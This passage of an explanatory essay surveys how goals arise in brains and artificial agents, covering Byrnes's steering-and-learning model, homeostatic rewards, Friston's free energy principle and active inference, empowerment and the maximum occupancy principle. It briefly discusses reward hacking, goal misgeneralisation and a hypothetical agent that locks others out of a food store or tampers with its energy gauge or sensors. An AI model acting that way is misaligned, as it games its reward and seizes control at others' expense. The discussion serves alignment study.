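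The steering part needs its own sensory processing. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome can't attach this reaction to the cells in the visual cortex that represent birds, because experience determines which cells, if any, will do so. So the brainstem has a separate detector, wired directly to a circuit for running away.

If Byrnes is right, useful behaviour in newborns must come either from the steering part or from learning that has already happened. Byrnes cites reviews that attribute most newborn movement to regions below the cortex, but admits that the evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue. By three months an infant has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb, which makes the theory harder to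 refute because a defender can explain an awkward result as very early learning.

Newer evidence comes from atlases of the mouse brain that classify neurons by the genes they use. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. The learning regions largely repeat the same cell types, as one would expect if most of the genome's detailed instructions were for the steering part. But swallowing and breathing also need specialised circuits, so we can't tell from the variety of cells how much of the steering part calculates rewards. Byrnes helped write the paper, so it isn't an independent endorsement of the theory, though the cell counts don't depend on him.

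### How learned values come to stand for drives

An inborn drive can respond to sugar on the tongue, but not to a plan to visit a bakery. The learning part connects them by learning a value function. A simple rule for updating the value $V$ of a thought or situation is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a child who has never eaten cake gets a reward of 8 from each slice, and $\alpha$ is one-half. The value of cake starts at 0 and rises to 4, then 6, then 7. The thought of going to the bakery now has a high value before any sugar reaches the child's tongue. If the baker starts using salt instead of sugar, the reward falls to 0 at once, but the value is still 3.5 after the first bad slice and 1.75 after the second. The child chooses by the learned value, which can be wrong about the reward.

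A designer therefore has to make the reward function match what they intend, and the value function match the reward function. Byrnes distinguishes these two requirements in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026). Reward hacking is a failure to meet the first, and goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, is a failure to meet the second.

In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone describes Byrnes's account of more complicated drives. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, even though the steering part has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Each starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning part and keeps those that help it predict a particular signal, such as a reward, goosebumps or crying, so learned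 ideas can trigger inborn reactions. For example, a baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in peekaboo. An adult's Thought Assessor for laughter may respond to a joke about a social blunder.

The details are speculative, but songbirds provide some support. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. As it practises, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. So a brain can calculate reward by comparing its own behaviour with a standard it learned, and it can switch that reward off when practice is over.

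### Adult aims and the analogy with evolution

When biologists say that genes "want" something, they mean only that genes which help their carriers reproduce become more common. A brain rewarded only for surviving and reproducing would learn almost nothing from those rewards, because they would come too late. Evolution instead produced rewards for things that usually help, such as food, warmth, play and company.

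Adult aims, such as Byrnes's example of wanting to get out of debt, are further removed from inborn drives. The genome contains no instruction about debt, and the steering part can't represent it. The aim develops from inborn drives and what a person has learned about money and other people. It is therefore a self-generated objective, and it may not help the person's genes at all.

Either step can go wrong when the world changes. Caribou migrate according to the length of the day, but the plants they eat grow according to the temperature, so climate change has caused a mismatch between the timing of the migration and the plants' growth. People inherited a liking for calorie-rich food and now have abundant sugar. Chen and Macosko compare this to reward hacking.

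AI researchers use evolution as an analogy in two ways. In the first, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) made prominent, evolution corresponds to training and a person corresponds to the trained system. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things, so training might produce a system with objectives that nobody selected for. In the second, which Byrnes uses for brain-like AI, the genome corresponds to code that engineers write, and training corresponds to a single lifetime of learning.

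The first version probably makes engineers look more helpless than they are. Evolution could only change the next generation's genes, whereas engineers can inspect a system and correct it during training. The obstacle in the second version is more definite. Engineers can choose the reward function, but if they want the system to cure Alzheimer's disease, they won't know in advance where the learned network will represent that concept. Similarly, a mouse's genome can't specify in advance where the cortex will represent birds.

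Understanding the designers' intention wouldn't make a system adopt it. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant for people to eat their children. People would understand the aliens and still refuse to be corrected.

### Drives with a set point

Many bodily drives are homeostatic, which means that they work to keep something near a set point. When an animal is undernourished, its steering part makes food more rewarding. A simple way to model this is to make the reward equal to the fall in distance from the set point. If $x_t$ is the body's energy level at step $t$ and $x^*$ is the set point, then

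$$r_t = |x_t - x^*| - |x_{t+1} - x^*|$$

Suppose the set point is 10. A meal that raises the level from 3 to 8 reduces the distance to the set point from 7 to 2, giving a reward of 5. A second meal that raises the level from 8 to 15 increases the distance from 2 to 5, giving a reward of −3. The total reward is 2, the same as for a single meal that raises the level from 3 to 15. As with the footballer's shaping bonuses, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the starting distance minus the final one.

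An agent that starts at 3 can therefore never collect more than 7 in total. It can't profit by starving itself and eating again either, because falling from 10 to 3 costs the 7 that it would earn on the way back. By contrast, an agent that earned 5 for every meal would earn 500 for a hundred meals and would always have a reason to eat another. (The free energy account of the brain treats a set point as something the body expects, with no separate reward.)

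But an agent with a bounded goal can still have reason to take drastic measures. Suppose the agent is at 10 and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that its food supply will fail and leave it at 3, an expected loss of 0.07. If it could remove the risk by locking everyone else out of the food store, it would avoid that loss, and the reward function doesn't penalize this. If the reward depended on the agent's energy gauge, it would do equally well by tampering with the gauge so that it always read 10.

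Learned aims do not inherit the limits of the inborn drives they serve. A person who learns that money prevents hunger may go on wanting more of it even when they are in no danger of hunger, because the desire for money has no set point. If a designer combines a bounded appetite with an unbounded drive to increase a company's bank balance, the system as a whole is unbounded.

### Copying human social drives

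Byrnes expects developers of brain-like AI to give it whatever drives suit them, such as increasing a bank balance, and argues that sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness wouldn't appear by themselves. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence, because they understand the world and other people but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Cannell is more hopeful that a general learner trained on human data would develop a humanlike mind by default, but agrees that the problem of giving it the right values remains. The example of sociopaths supports Byrnes's view, since they grow up with the same language and culture as everyone else.

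Byrnes therefore proposes to work out how human social instincts operate and to build something similar into machines. The approach appeals to him partly because human sympathy depends on what people think as well as what they visibly do. Byrnes believes that reward functions based only on visible behaviour will always produce badly misaligned brain-like AI. He makes the same objection to Silver and Sutton's plan to let users' feedback adjust the reward.

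Neuroscientists have found some of the relevant circuits. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive after isolation, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found hypothalamic neurons that control mating. Researchers have also located circuits for laughter in tickled rats. In people, the evidence comes from unusual medical cases. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain.

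These findings are far from a design for sympathy. The human hypothalamus is too small for ordinary brain scanners to see easily, according to an interview from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. Byrnes sketched a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and issued a revised version in May 2026. *Social drives 1* describes its centre as a "compassion / spite circuit" linking a handful of hypothetical neuron groups. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier attempt, gives examples of the kind of algorithm to look for but doesn't claim to be complete or accurate.

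Another problem is that people have jealousy and spite as well as compassion, so engineers would have to copy some social drives and leave out others that may share the same machinery. Chen and Macosko are more optimistic about the brain's design as a whole. They suggest that AI systems are hard to align partly because they lack the many opposing drives that keep animals in check. But they also blame obesity, addiction and depression largely on those drives, now that people's surroundings have changed. A powerful AI could change its surroundings much faster.

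Readers of Byrnes's sketch have asked whether sympathy would last in a system that seeks reward. If noticing someone's pain is unpleasant, the system might learn to stop noticing. One commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* replied that the knowledge that reveals another person's pain usually has other uses. For example, a security expert who can tell from a data breach that someone will suffer also earns a living from that expertise, and would lose more than they gained by forgetting it. This answer is reasonable for skills with many uses, but it doesn't explain why a system would keep knowledge whose only effect was to make it feel bad.

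The proposal also depends on Byrnes's forecast that general intelligence will come from systems built like the brain and not from language models. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models are sufficient for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Marblestone also thinks that testing the theory properly would require huge brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years, and AI developers may not wait for the results.

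## The free energy principle and goals written as expectations

A theorist can model an animal as expecting to be at its set point and acting to make this come true, rather than as receiving a reward for moving towards that point. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a general theory on this idea and called it the free energy principle.

The theory starts from what a living thing must do to survive. As *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* explains, a living thing has a boundary between its inside and its surroundings, and only a few of the states it could be in will keep that boundary intact. So it must mostly have the sensations that go with those states. Friston measures how far an observation $o$ departs from this pattern by its *surprise*:

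$$-\ln p(o \mid m)$$

Here $m$ is the creature's *generative model*, a model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it senses. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

The creature usually can't calculate surprise, because it would have to add up every possible cause of the observation. Instead it can hold an approximate belief $q(s)$ about the hidden cause $s$ and reduce a quantity called *variational free energy*. *Brain activity and cognition* gives the formula, here in slightly different symbols:

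$$F = -\ln p(o \mid m) + D\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o, m)\right]$$

The first term is surprise. The second is a divergence, which measures how far the creature's belief is from the one that perfect reasoning would reach. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The formula still contains surprise, but it can be rearranged into two terms that the creature can calculate:

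$$F = D\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid m)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(o \mid s, m)\right]$$

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) calls the first term complexity and the second accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the model's prior assumptions, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation.

Suppose a creature's model says that a heater is equally likely to be on or off, and that the chance of feeling warm is 0.9 if it is on and 0.3 if it is off. The overall chance of feeling warm is then 0.6. The creature feels warm, which has a surprise of 0.51. If it still puts the probability that the heater is on at 0.5, its free energy is 0.65. Correctly raising that probability to 0.75 lowers free energy to 0.51, and no other belief about the heater would lower it further. If the creature had felt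 cold instead, the surprise would have been 0.92, and it could have switched the heater on to make feeling warm more likely.

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists three ways to lower free energy: changing beliefs (perception), changing the model (learning) and changing the world (action).

### A description and a method

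The free energy principle is meant to describe anything that persists. Friston and colleagues apply it even to rocks, whose interiors in a sense "know" that their surroundings are below the melting point of rock. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston points out that the phrase "as if" occurs often in the founding papers. On this reading, things that persist behave as if they were reducing free energy, whether or not anything inside them calculates it.

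Active inference is a method for building agents, and also a theory of how brains work. An active inference agent has an explicit model and chooses actions by calculating with it. Since it can't know its future observations, it scores each plan by its *expected free energy*. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use a version that can be summarised as

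$$G_t(\pi) = \underbrace{D\left[q(s_t \mid \pi)\,\|\,p^*(s_t)\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[H[p(o_t \mid s_t)]\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \text{novelty}$$

The agent adds this up over the steps of the plan $\pi$ and favours plans with low totals. Risk is the gap between where the plan will probably lead and where the agent prefers to be. Ambiguity is how unclear the agent's observations would be there, so an agent in a dark room has a reason to turn on the light. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about how its world works. In *BRAIN* (2026), for example, an agent that manages a mobile network may give one part of the network extra capacity just to see whether traffic improves.

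The purpose enters through $p^*$, the agent's *prior preferences*. These are a probability distribution over states or observations that encodes what the agent seeks. Suppose an agent's preferences are 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. Plan A makes it warm with probability 0.8, and plan B with probability 0.5. Using risk alone, the scores are

$$D_A = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.04 \qquad D_B = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

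so the agent chooses A. If the designer swaps the preferences, to 0.1 for warm and 0.9 for cold, plan A scores about 1.36 and plan B still scores 0.51, so the agent chooses B. The principle and the formula are the same in both cases, but the behaviour is reversed.

Writing a goal as a probability can also have an unintended effect. With the original preferences, a plan certain to make the agent warm would score $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11, which is worse than plan A, because the agent is trying to match a pattern in which it is sometimes cold. A designer who wants the agent to be warm as often as possible has to set the preference for warmth close to 1. At 0.99, the certain plan scores 0.01 and plan A scores 0.43.

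Readers of *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (Alexander, 2018) were puzzled by the same feature. One asked why someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 should want a mixture that is three-quarters apples rather than only apples. Eli Sennesh, who worked in a lab close to Friston's field, had explained that such a goal specifies how often the agent wants to see each outcome. This differs from an instruction to get as much as possible, and a designer has to know which of the two they are giving.

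### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan and colleagues observe that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how a designer should choose these preferences. They compared four ways of choosing them, using an agent in a three-by-three grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right in four moves. It always knew which square it was in, but it had to learn where each move led. Of the 256 possible plans, only 6 reached the goal.

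A hard goal put nearly all of an agent's preference on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several squares according to their distance from the goal. Some agents also had *goal shaping*, a different preference for each step that led them along a route. The others had the same preference at every step. Combining these options gave four kinds of agent, and the team trained ten of each kind for 200 episodes.

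The agents with hard, shaped goals did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft, shaped goals took longer and still failed occasionally in later episodes. When the goals were not shaped, the success rate fell sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60 per cent of the agents reached the goal in most later episodes. Without shaping, soft goals did slightly better than hard ones.

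Unshaped goals cause trouble partly because of how risk is calculated. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares. An agent that knows a correct route expects its first three moves to take it to squares it doesn't prefer. Each of those moves scores 4.6 and the last scores 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where another plan leads, all nine squares seem equally likely at every move, and the total is 7.6. The unknown plan therefore looks better than the correct one because its risk is lower. With shaping, the preferences follow the route, and the correct plan scores about 0.3.

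Torresan and colleagues found this pattern in their agents, which sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. The agents often succeeded anyway because they added up the support for each move across all the plans instead of following the top-rated one, and moving right or down usually had the most support.

Shaping also had a drawback, because the shaped agents settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid, whereas the unshaped agents found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might therefore cope better if a route were blocked, but didn't test this. A designer who specifies every intermediate step gets reliable behaviour, but has to know a good route beforehand.

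### The dark room

A well-known objection to the free energy principle is that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that "There's more to life than that" because this option has limited appeal.

Friston has answered that the objection is partly right and is "a nice description of going to bed". But he says nobody can stay in bed for long, because they will become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, and those are surprising states. Alexander replied that if this were so, everyone's true desire would be to rest in bed and they would get up only grudgingly to stay alive, which isn't what we see.

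A better answer is that surprise depends on the model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, evolution and experience give creatures prior beliefs about the states they should be in, and most creatures would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. This solves the problem only because the model already includes the creature's needs. A creature whose model gave a high probability to darkness and silence would stay in the room, and the principle would describe it equally well.

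Someone therefore has to put the right expectations into an artificial agent. Sennesh cited a Friston paper in which a simulated car learns to climb a hill. Friston first exposed the car to surroundings that taught it where to go. He then stopped it from updating its perceptions, so it could reduce free energy only by acting. The car then tried to climb. Sennesh called this "downright cheating". At the least, the example shows that the car's goal came from its training and not from the free energy principle.

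### A principle that no experiment could refute

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of learning and steering parts relies on ordinary rewards, raised several objections in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). The first is that the principle is a tautology, which its supporters largely accept. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls it almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody can use by itself to learn how to throw a ball. Critics can still dispute the mathematics and its scope. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted the results of one technical critique but denied that they undermine the principle.

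A tautology can be useful, as mathematical theorems are. Byrnes judges a tautology's usefulness by whether people run into it when they work on practical problems, as physicists constantly run into the link between symmetries and conservation laws. Byrnes thinks the free energy principle fails this test. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in a strained sense, and engineers who want to know what happens when two thermostats control one heater will find it easier to think in terms of feedback. A lizard that moves between sun and shade is likewise easier to understand as seeking a reward that depends on how warm it feels.

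Roman Leventov argued in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that control theory works well for systems that engineers design but is incomplete for brains and trained networks. He added that a general framework could help people discuss the safety of AI systems whose design they don't yet know. As an example, Leventov cited DishBrain, an experiment in which a culture of neurons appeared to learn the video game Pong, and argued that this would be hard to explain without active inference. A commenter replied that the neurons seemed to hit the ball only about once per rally, which suggested very little learning. Leventov admitted to having only skimmed the paper and said that the example wasn't central.

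Jeff Beck offers a more interesting defence in a comment on Byrnes's post. Mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set, and found that this leads to contradictions only when they tried to write the rules down exactly. He suggests that our ideas of belief and agency might contain similar contradictions, so it is worth looking for exact definitions that fit with physics. Byrnes answered that someone who fully understands a robot's algorithm can predict what it will do without deciding whether it has beliefs. That seems right for a designer. Even Leventov prefers to treat active inference as merely inspired by the free energy principle. On that view, the principle doesn't have to explain where an agent's preferences come from.

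In 2024 Byrnes added that wanting something is different from expecting it. A person may hope to win the lottery without expecting to, or expect a tax bill without wanting one. Active inference software can handle this difference because an agent like those in the grid has one distribution for what it predicts and another for what it prefers, although "expectation" is then an odd name for the second distribution.

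Mixing desires with beliefs can cause wishful thinking. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) keep their agent's model of how the world changes fixed during planning, because the agent would otherwise become optimistic and favour plans that succeed only by luck. This supports Byrnes's view that a good design keeps desires and beliefs separate.

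### Preferences and reward

A designer can turn any reward function $r$ into preferences by making the probability of an outcome proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. Then

$$-\ln p^*(o) = -\frac{r(o)}{\tau} + \text{constant}$$

so a high reward is the same thing as a low surprise. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) uses this to show that if the agent knows its world perfectly, reducing expected free energy becomes a familiar form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward plus a bonus for variety. Friston and colleagues put it the other way round. For them, reinforcement learning is the special case in which an agent has a precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and only vague preferences about everything else. Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing the preferences effectively amounts to designing a reward function. In *Curiosity-Driven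 Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), the term that represents the robot's goal simply is a reward that the experimenters designed.

Active inference still differs from maximising a reward in some ways. An agent with a preference of 0.9 for warmth can favour a plan with exactly that chance of warmth over every other plan. No Markov reward can do this, for the same reason that none can make an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only best strategy. The value of information also depends on what the agent already believes, so it isn't a fixed reward for reaching a state. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that active inference belongs to a wider class of problems, in which the objective can depend on the whole pattern of states that an agent visits. This places it within the theory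 of reinforcement learning, though not the simple form where rewards add up.

Supporters also regard curiosity as a consequence of the theory, whereas reinforcement learning adds it as a bonus. But there is more than one way to extend free energy into the future. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative formula in which the information term has the opposite sign, so an agent would avoid informative outcomes instead of seeking them. The paper recommends this formula where safety is critical and exploration is unwelcome. So the principle alone doesn't make an agent curious, and the designer has to choose a formula that does.

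The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the agent wants its goal, so a designer who sets it also sets how much the agent explores, perhaps without noticing. Suppose one plan earns a reward of 1 and teaches the agent nothing, while a second earns 0.6 and teaches it 0.5 nats. An active inference agent scores each plan by dividing the reward by $\tau$ and then adding the information gained. At a temperature of 1, the plans score 1 and 1.1, so the agent explores by choosing the second. At a temperature of 0.5, they score 2 and 1.7, so it chooses the first for its larger reward.

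Nuijten and de Vries make this point about their own agent, which learned to control simulated machines from scratch. One task was to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright. They gave the agent the reward function as its preferences and compared it with four reward-maximising systems, one of which had an exploration bonus that they tuned separately for each task. By its tenth episode, the agent kept the pendulum upright 75 per cent of the time and a pole on a moving cart upright 89 per cent of the time, more than any of the other systems. When they removed the information terms, the agent didn't reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four tasks, although random actions reached it.

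This is good evidence that seeking information helps when rewards are rare. It also suggests a practical advantage, because one temperature worked for every task, while the best weight for the rival's exploration bonus changed from task to task. On the three tasks where the pair tried other values, the agent still succeeded with a preference scale ten times smaller. Earlier active inference agents had often only matched ordinary reinforcement learning, according to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026). But the experiment doesn't test whether preferences are a better way to express a purpose, since all the systems received the same reward.

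### Claims about alignment

Friston and colleagues at the company VERSES AI want to build networks of people and machines that share parts of their models of the world. In their view, an agent's preferences define "the kind of thing I am", and an intelligent agent satisfies many constraints instead of maximising one reward. They expect such agents to take other people's perspectives and to ask users what they want. They argue that people could question these agents and examine their reasoning, because the agents would have explicit beliefs about distinct states of the world.

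That is plausible for the nine-square grid, where anyone can read the agent's preferred square from the table of preferences, but less so for an agent that learns its own model. Nuijten and de Vries put preferences only on observations, because the internal states that their agent learns have no fixed meaning. Preferences over observations also leave the agent free to tamper with its sensors, as with the energy gauge.

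The paper's timetable allowed one year for a stage it equated with artificial general intelligence, two years for machines that understand their users' dispositions, and eight for a collective superintelligence. Progress has been much slower. When Nuijten and de Vries published their work in November 2026, planners that used expected free energy had explored only worlds whose structure people had given them. Friston and colleagues acknowledged that their approach wouldn't remove the dangers of biased data or the abuse of power, which they thought would need regulation and new social norms.

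Walters and colleagues tested a more modest idea. They gave some simulated cars a gatekeeper, a separate program that predicts the risk to nearby traffic and overrides the driving program when that risk is too high. The gatekeeper measures risk using the preferences of the people responsible. The driving program has no access to these preferences, which should make them harder to exploit. Gatekeepers made the traffic safer even when few cars had them. But the team had to write a formula for good driving that combined speed, collisions and distance from other cars, and they chose several of its constants by rule of thumb.

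Beck has proposed learning the preferences from people. Engineers would record which actions people take in some field and what results they get, and train an agent to reproduce both patterns. They would then ask the agent for slightly better results while keeping the pattern of actions the same, so that an agent told to end hunger couldn't do it by killing everyone. Nobody has reported a test of this, and Beck concedes that some combinations of actions and results may be impossible. Byrnes likes the aim but doubts the method would work for research, because much of what researchers do, such as brainstorming, leaves no visible action to record, and a new idea is by definition not in the data.

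## Entropy, open options and other goals taken from physics

An active inference agent can't act until somebody has written down its preferences. Several researchers have proposed goals that seem not to need written preferences. An agent could keep as many futures open as possible and decide later what to do with them. The proposals use entropy, which is higher when there are more possibilities and when they are more equally likely. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

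### Causal entropic forces

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer suggested that a force could produce intelligent behaviour. Some familiar forces come from entropy. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can coil up in far more ways than they can lie straight. Wissner-Gross and Freer's force depends on a system's possible futures instead of its present arrangement:

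$$F(x) = T\,\nabla S(x) \qquad S(x) = -\int q(\tau \mid x)\, \ln q(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a path that the system might follow over a fixed period, and $q(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability of that path if the system starts at $x$. $S$ is the causal entropy, and $T$ sets the strength of the force. The force pushes in the direction where $S$ rises fastest. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) says this force drives systems towards nearby states that permit "a greater number of available paths".

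Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and balanced it. In a puzzle modelled on tool use by animals, a disk used a second disk to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. In the last simulation, two disks pulled in unison to bring an object within reach. The researchers specified no reward for any of these behaviours, although they chose the objects, the time horizon and the strength of the force.

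*Comment* (Kappen, 2013) argued that the force in such simulations should be zero. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. In these examples the uncertainty comes from random kicks that are equally strong everywhere, so ten kicks add the same amount whether the particle starts in the middle of the box or in a corner. The force follows the slope of the entropy, so it is zero if the entropy is the same everywhere. Bouncing off the walls doesn't change the entropy, because a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that carries straight on. If time is continuous, the entropy is infinite. A finite version has to compare the motion with some reference motion, and the original paper didn't specify one.

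Kappen conceded that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation tasks, but not the particle or the pole. Walls that ended a path on contact could also produce a force, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. The simulated pole still swung up, but this criticism means that the formula fails to explain why, which leaves little support for a general law of intelligence.

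### Empowerment on a grid

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a related quantity, empowerment, in 2005. It measures how much information an agent's actions could carry to a later state of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give a formula that is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

$A$ is a sequence of actions that starts in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state it leads to. The first entropy is high if the agent could bring about many different outcomes. The second is high if the outcome remains uncertain even when the actions are known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, and it gives the state a score but doesn't determine what the agent will do.

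Suppose an agent on a large, empty grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each move has a certain outcome, so the second entropy is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares within reach. In one step, the agent can reach five squares from the open, which gives $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, but only three from a corner, which gives $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. In two steps, it can reach 13 squares from the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). If the agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest empowerment, it will move from the corner to the edge and then into the open, although nobody told it to avoid corners.

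Unpredictability alone doesn't attract an agent that maximizes empowerment. If a gale carried the agent to one of five squares at random whatever it did, the outcomes would have an entropy of 2.32 bits, but its empowerment would be zero because knowing its action would not reduce that entropy.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the options are for. Five squares of food and five squares of burning coals both give 2.32 bits. If the corner had seven light switches and the agent could flip one instead of moving, the corner would offer ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits, so the agent would stay there and flip switches. The designer can prevent this with what *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls a sensor, which selects the parts of the later state that count. If the sensor records only the agent's position, the corner falls back to 1.58 bits. So the designer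 still decides which options matter, by choosing the sensor and the number of steps.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Two steps in the open can follow 25 different routes, although they lead to only 13 squares. Empowerment counts the squares. The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, counts the routes. An agent that follows it tries to maximise

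$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( \alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t) \big)\right]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The designer sets the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure that meets a few natural conditions, such as that rare paths count for more and that a path's occupancy is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

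A dead agent has only one option, so its reward is zero from then on. With a finite set of moves, entropy is never negative, so the agent has a reason to survive. How careful it is depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose one room offers five moves and no danger, and another offers nine moves but a one-in-ten chance of death at every step. Using natural logarithms and counting only the variety of choices, the safe room is worth 16.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and the dangerous one 11.6. At $\gamma = 0.5$ they are worth 3.2 and 4.0, so a short-sighted agent would choose the dangerous room.

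In one experiment, an agent lived in four rooms with food in a corner of each. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died if it ran out. The occupancy agent explored all four rooms and headed almost straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time at one food source, and an agent that moved at random soon starved. In another experiment, a simulated mouse had to lure a cat away from some food by running round an obstacle. The occupancy agent ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90 per cent of the circuits made by an agent rewarded for staying alive were clockwise. The reward-maximising agents were given enough random actions to make them live about as long as the occupancy agents, so the difference in variety didn't come from a difference in lifespan.

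A simulated four-legged robot that followed the principle also learned to stand, walk, jump and spin without being rewarded for it. With a cart and pole, the occupancy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, whereas an empowerment agent held it upright, where small pushes have the largest effects. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything. These agents switch between looking for food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

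These agents have no explicit task, but their designers defined what counts as death. The robot "died" if its body touched the ground, so it had to learn to stay up. The cart's run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. These endings work like the absorbing walls in Kappen's comment, and a designer who chooses them specifies part of the agent's purpose.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe what they call a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When $\beta$ was 0, the fence was open about half the time. When $\beta$ was 1, the agent almost always left it open, because the pet's movements then added to the entropy of the world. But "altruism" is too generous a word, because the agent would gain just as much from a pet running in panic as from one playing.

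### Dissipation-driven adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England used thermodynamics to study how matter can come to look adapted to its surroundings without a designer. For a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$, physics relates the probability of a detailed sequence of changes to the probability of the same sequence in reverse:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{Q/kT}$$

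$Q$ is the heat that the system releases during the change, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases $5kT$ of heat is about 148 times as probable as its reverse. If light or shaking keeps supplying energy, the system can absorb some of it, use it to get into a new arrangement, and release it as heat, which makes the change hard to undo. Over time, the system may end up in arrangements that it reached by absorbing and releasing an unusually large amount of energy. Some of these arrangements will look well suited to the energy source.

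This doesn't mean that matter tries to dissipate energy, or even that it dissipates as much as possible in the end. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note may absorb enough energy to shatter, but the fragments hardly respond to it. The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly a change happens, so a change that would be hard to reverse may never occur.

England's idea might help explain how things with purposes first arose. It doesn't imply that a glass has a purpose, or determine which purpose a designer should give a machine. It also doesn't support the maximum occupancy principle, because the entropy produced by releasing heat is different from the entropy of an agent's choices. For example, a simulated mouse that varies its route needn't make the computer release more heat than one that always turns left.

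### Kiefer's argument about hardware

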